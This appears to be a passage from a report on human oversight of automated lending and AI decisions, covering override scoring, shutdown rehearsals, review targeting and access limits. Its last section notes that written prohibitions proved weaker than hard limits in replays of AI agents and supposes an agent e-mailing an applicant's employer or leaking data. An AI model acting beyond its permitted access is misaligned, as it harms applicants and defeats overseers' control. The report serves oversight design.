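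Comparison groups can require many cases. Suppose underwriters reduce the size of 50 loans a week, and the lender ignores a random half of the reductions. If smaller loans lower the default rate from 8 to 6 per cent, the lender needs about 2,500 loans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take almost two years, and the lender would then have to wait for the last loans to be repaid or default. The method is much more practical for frequent actions with quick results, such as reminders to send a missing document.

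A cheaper measure is to score overrides. For each override, the lender records the system's decision, the underwriter's decision and her reason, and later checks which decision was better. Angelova and colleagues did something similar with real bail cases, although they had to estimate some of the outcomes. The lender could score the loans an underwriter approved against the system's decision, but not her refusals, because it wouldn't learn whether those applicants would have repaid. She could therefore earn an excellent score while refusing many people who would have repaid.

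### Rehearsing a shutdown

The lender could test how quickly it can stop its system by running a copy on old applications, introducing a fault and sending the alerts to the staff on duty without warning them. It would then time each step. If staff take 40 minutes to notice the fault, 20 to find the cause, 15 to reach someone with authority and 5 to stop the system, the same fault in a live system handling 60 applications an hour would affect 80 applicants over those 80 minutes. Staff should then practise finding the affected applicants and handling new applications without the software.

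A rehearsal at Knight Capital might have revealed that staff didn't read the warning e-mails and that the account limit blocked nothing. But one accident can't show how much rehearsals shorten real shutdowns, and the surveys of executives didn't measure how long shutdowns took. A rehearsal that staff expect on a Tuesday morning can also mislead, because it measures how fast they respond when they are ready. The lender should therefore also hold one at night, with a fault that nobody has practised.

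### Judging first

Reviewers can't simply copy a system's decision if they write down their own before seeing it. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent. In Dong and colleagues' study, 12 experts first rated 12 teaching videos alone and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. The experts were also somewhat able to spot bad advice. Given one planted error and one correct score, they would report less agreement with the error about 77 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent.

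All the experts judged first, so the study can't show that the order helped. The researchers also used the AI's comments when deciding the right scores, which may have exaggerated the improvement. The experts were paid participants recruited from universities, and the study did not take place in a working organisation.

Judging an application before seeing the system's recommendation takes time, because the underwriter has to assess every case without help. But the lender learns how often a recommendation changes her mind and whether the change was for the better. The lender could reduce the extra work by asking for a first judgement on a random tenth of her cases.

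### Limiting overrides

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people remain willing to use a system when they can make only small adjustments. This limit also reduces the damage from bad adjustments, but it stops an underwriter from rejecting a high-scoring application that contains a forged payslip. Zalando's results suggest that a firm could instead use its own forecasts to filter out the least promising overrides.

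The lender has no such forecast for a forged payslip. It could allow an override of any size if the underwriter names the wrong input, and set a weekly limit on all other overrides. This rule is inferred from the cases in which overrides helped, and the lender would have to test it. Underwriters might also learn to name an input whenever they have a bad feeling about an applicant.

### Sending reviewers the right cases

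Choosing well which cases people review can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews on 10,000 applications. The system that needed fewer reviews was probably better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

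A firm that reviews only the cases its software flags will never see the errors the software can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. No agency in the study tested these simulated results by trying both methods on real payments.

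Flags also need the right threshold. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of a person working with an automated alarm, showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the person and alarm together. A vendor that tunes its flags without the lender's underwriters may therefore choose the wrong threshold.

### Time, information and authority

Review can work well when people have the time and know what the right answer is. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes medical notes, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The clinicians had presumably been present when the patient spoke, so they had information the software lacked. In simulations of newer systems, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average.

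Whether checking is worth that time depends on the error rate. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every figure in a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. If similar times applied to the lender, it should thoroughly check borderline applications, because the system gets 10 per cent of them wrong, but not the other 9,000, where it gets about 1 per cent wrong.

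Training overseers is a less certain remedy, as is showing them how confident the system is. Sterz and colleagues report that both have had inconsistent benefits.

Authority has to be clear as well as sufficient. Gaube and colleagues mapped who was responsible for overseeing a hiring system and found two official overseers, each of whom might leave problems to the other. A second reviewer at the lender could reassure its managers while making both reviewers less careful. The lender can check this by planting errors and comparing how many are caught with one reviewer and with two.

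### Limits set in advance

An AI agent with no access to e-mail can't e-mail an applicant's employer, however it interprets its instructions. The AISI replays showed that a written prohibition is weaker. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic barrier stopped far more dangerous commands than human approval did. The experiment used paid testers, so it doesn't show how many incidents such barriers prevent in real firms.

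Limits also block useful work. Without e-mail, the lender's agent can't ask applicants for missing payslips. The lender could instead let it e-mail only the address on the application, which would remove most of the danger. But the agent could still send an applicant someone else's data, so a manager who hears that "its e-mail is restricted" may overestimate how safe she is.

Staff may also loosen a limit when it slows them down, as many Claude Code users did, or the limit may never have worked, as at Knight. The lender should therefore have a test agent regularly try to send a forbidden message, and check whether the system blocks it or only records it.
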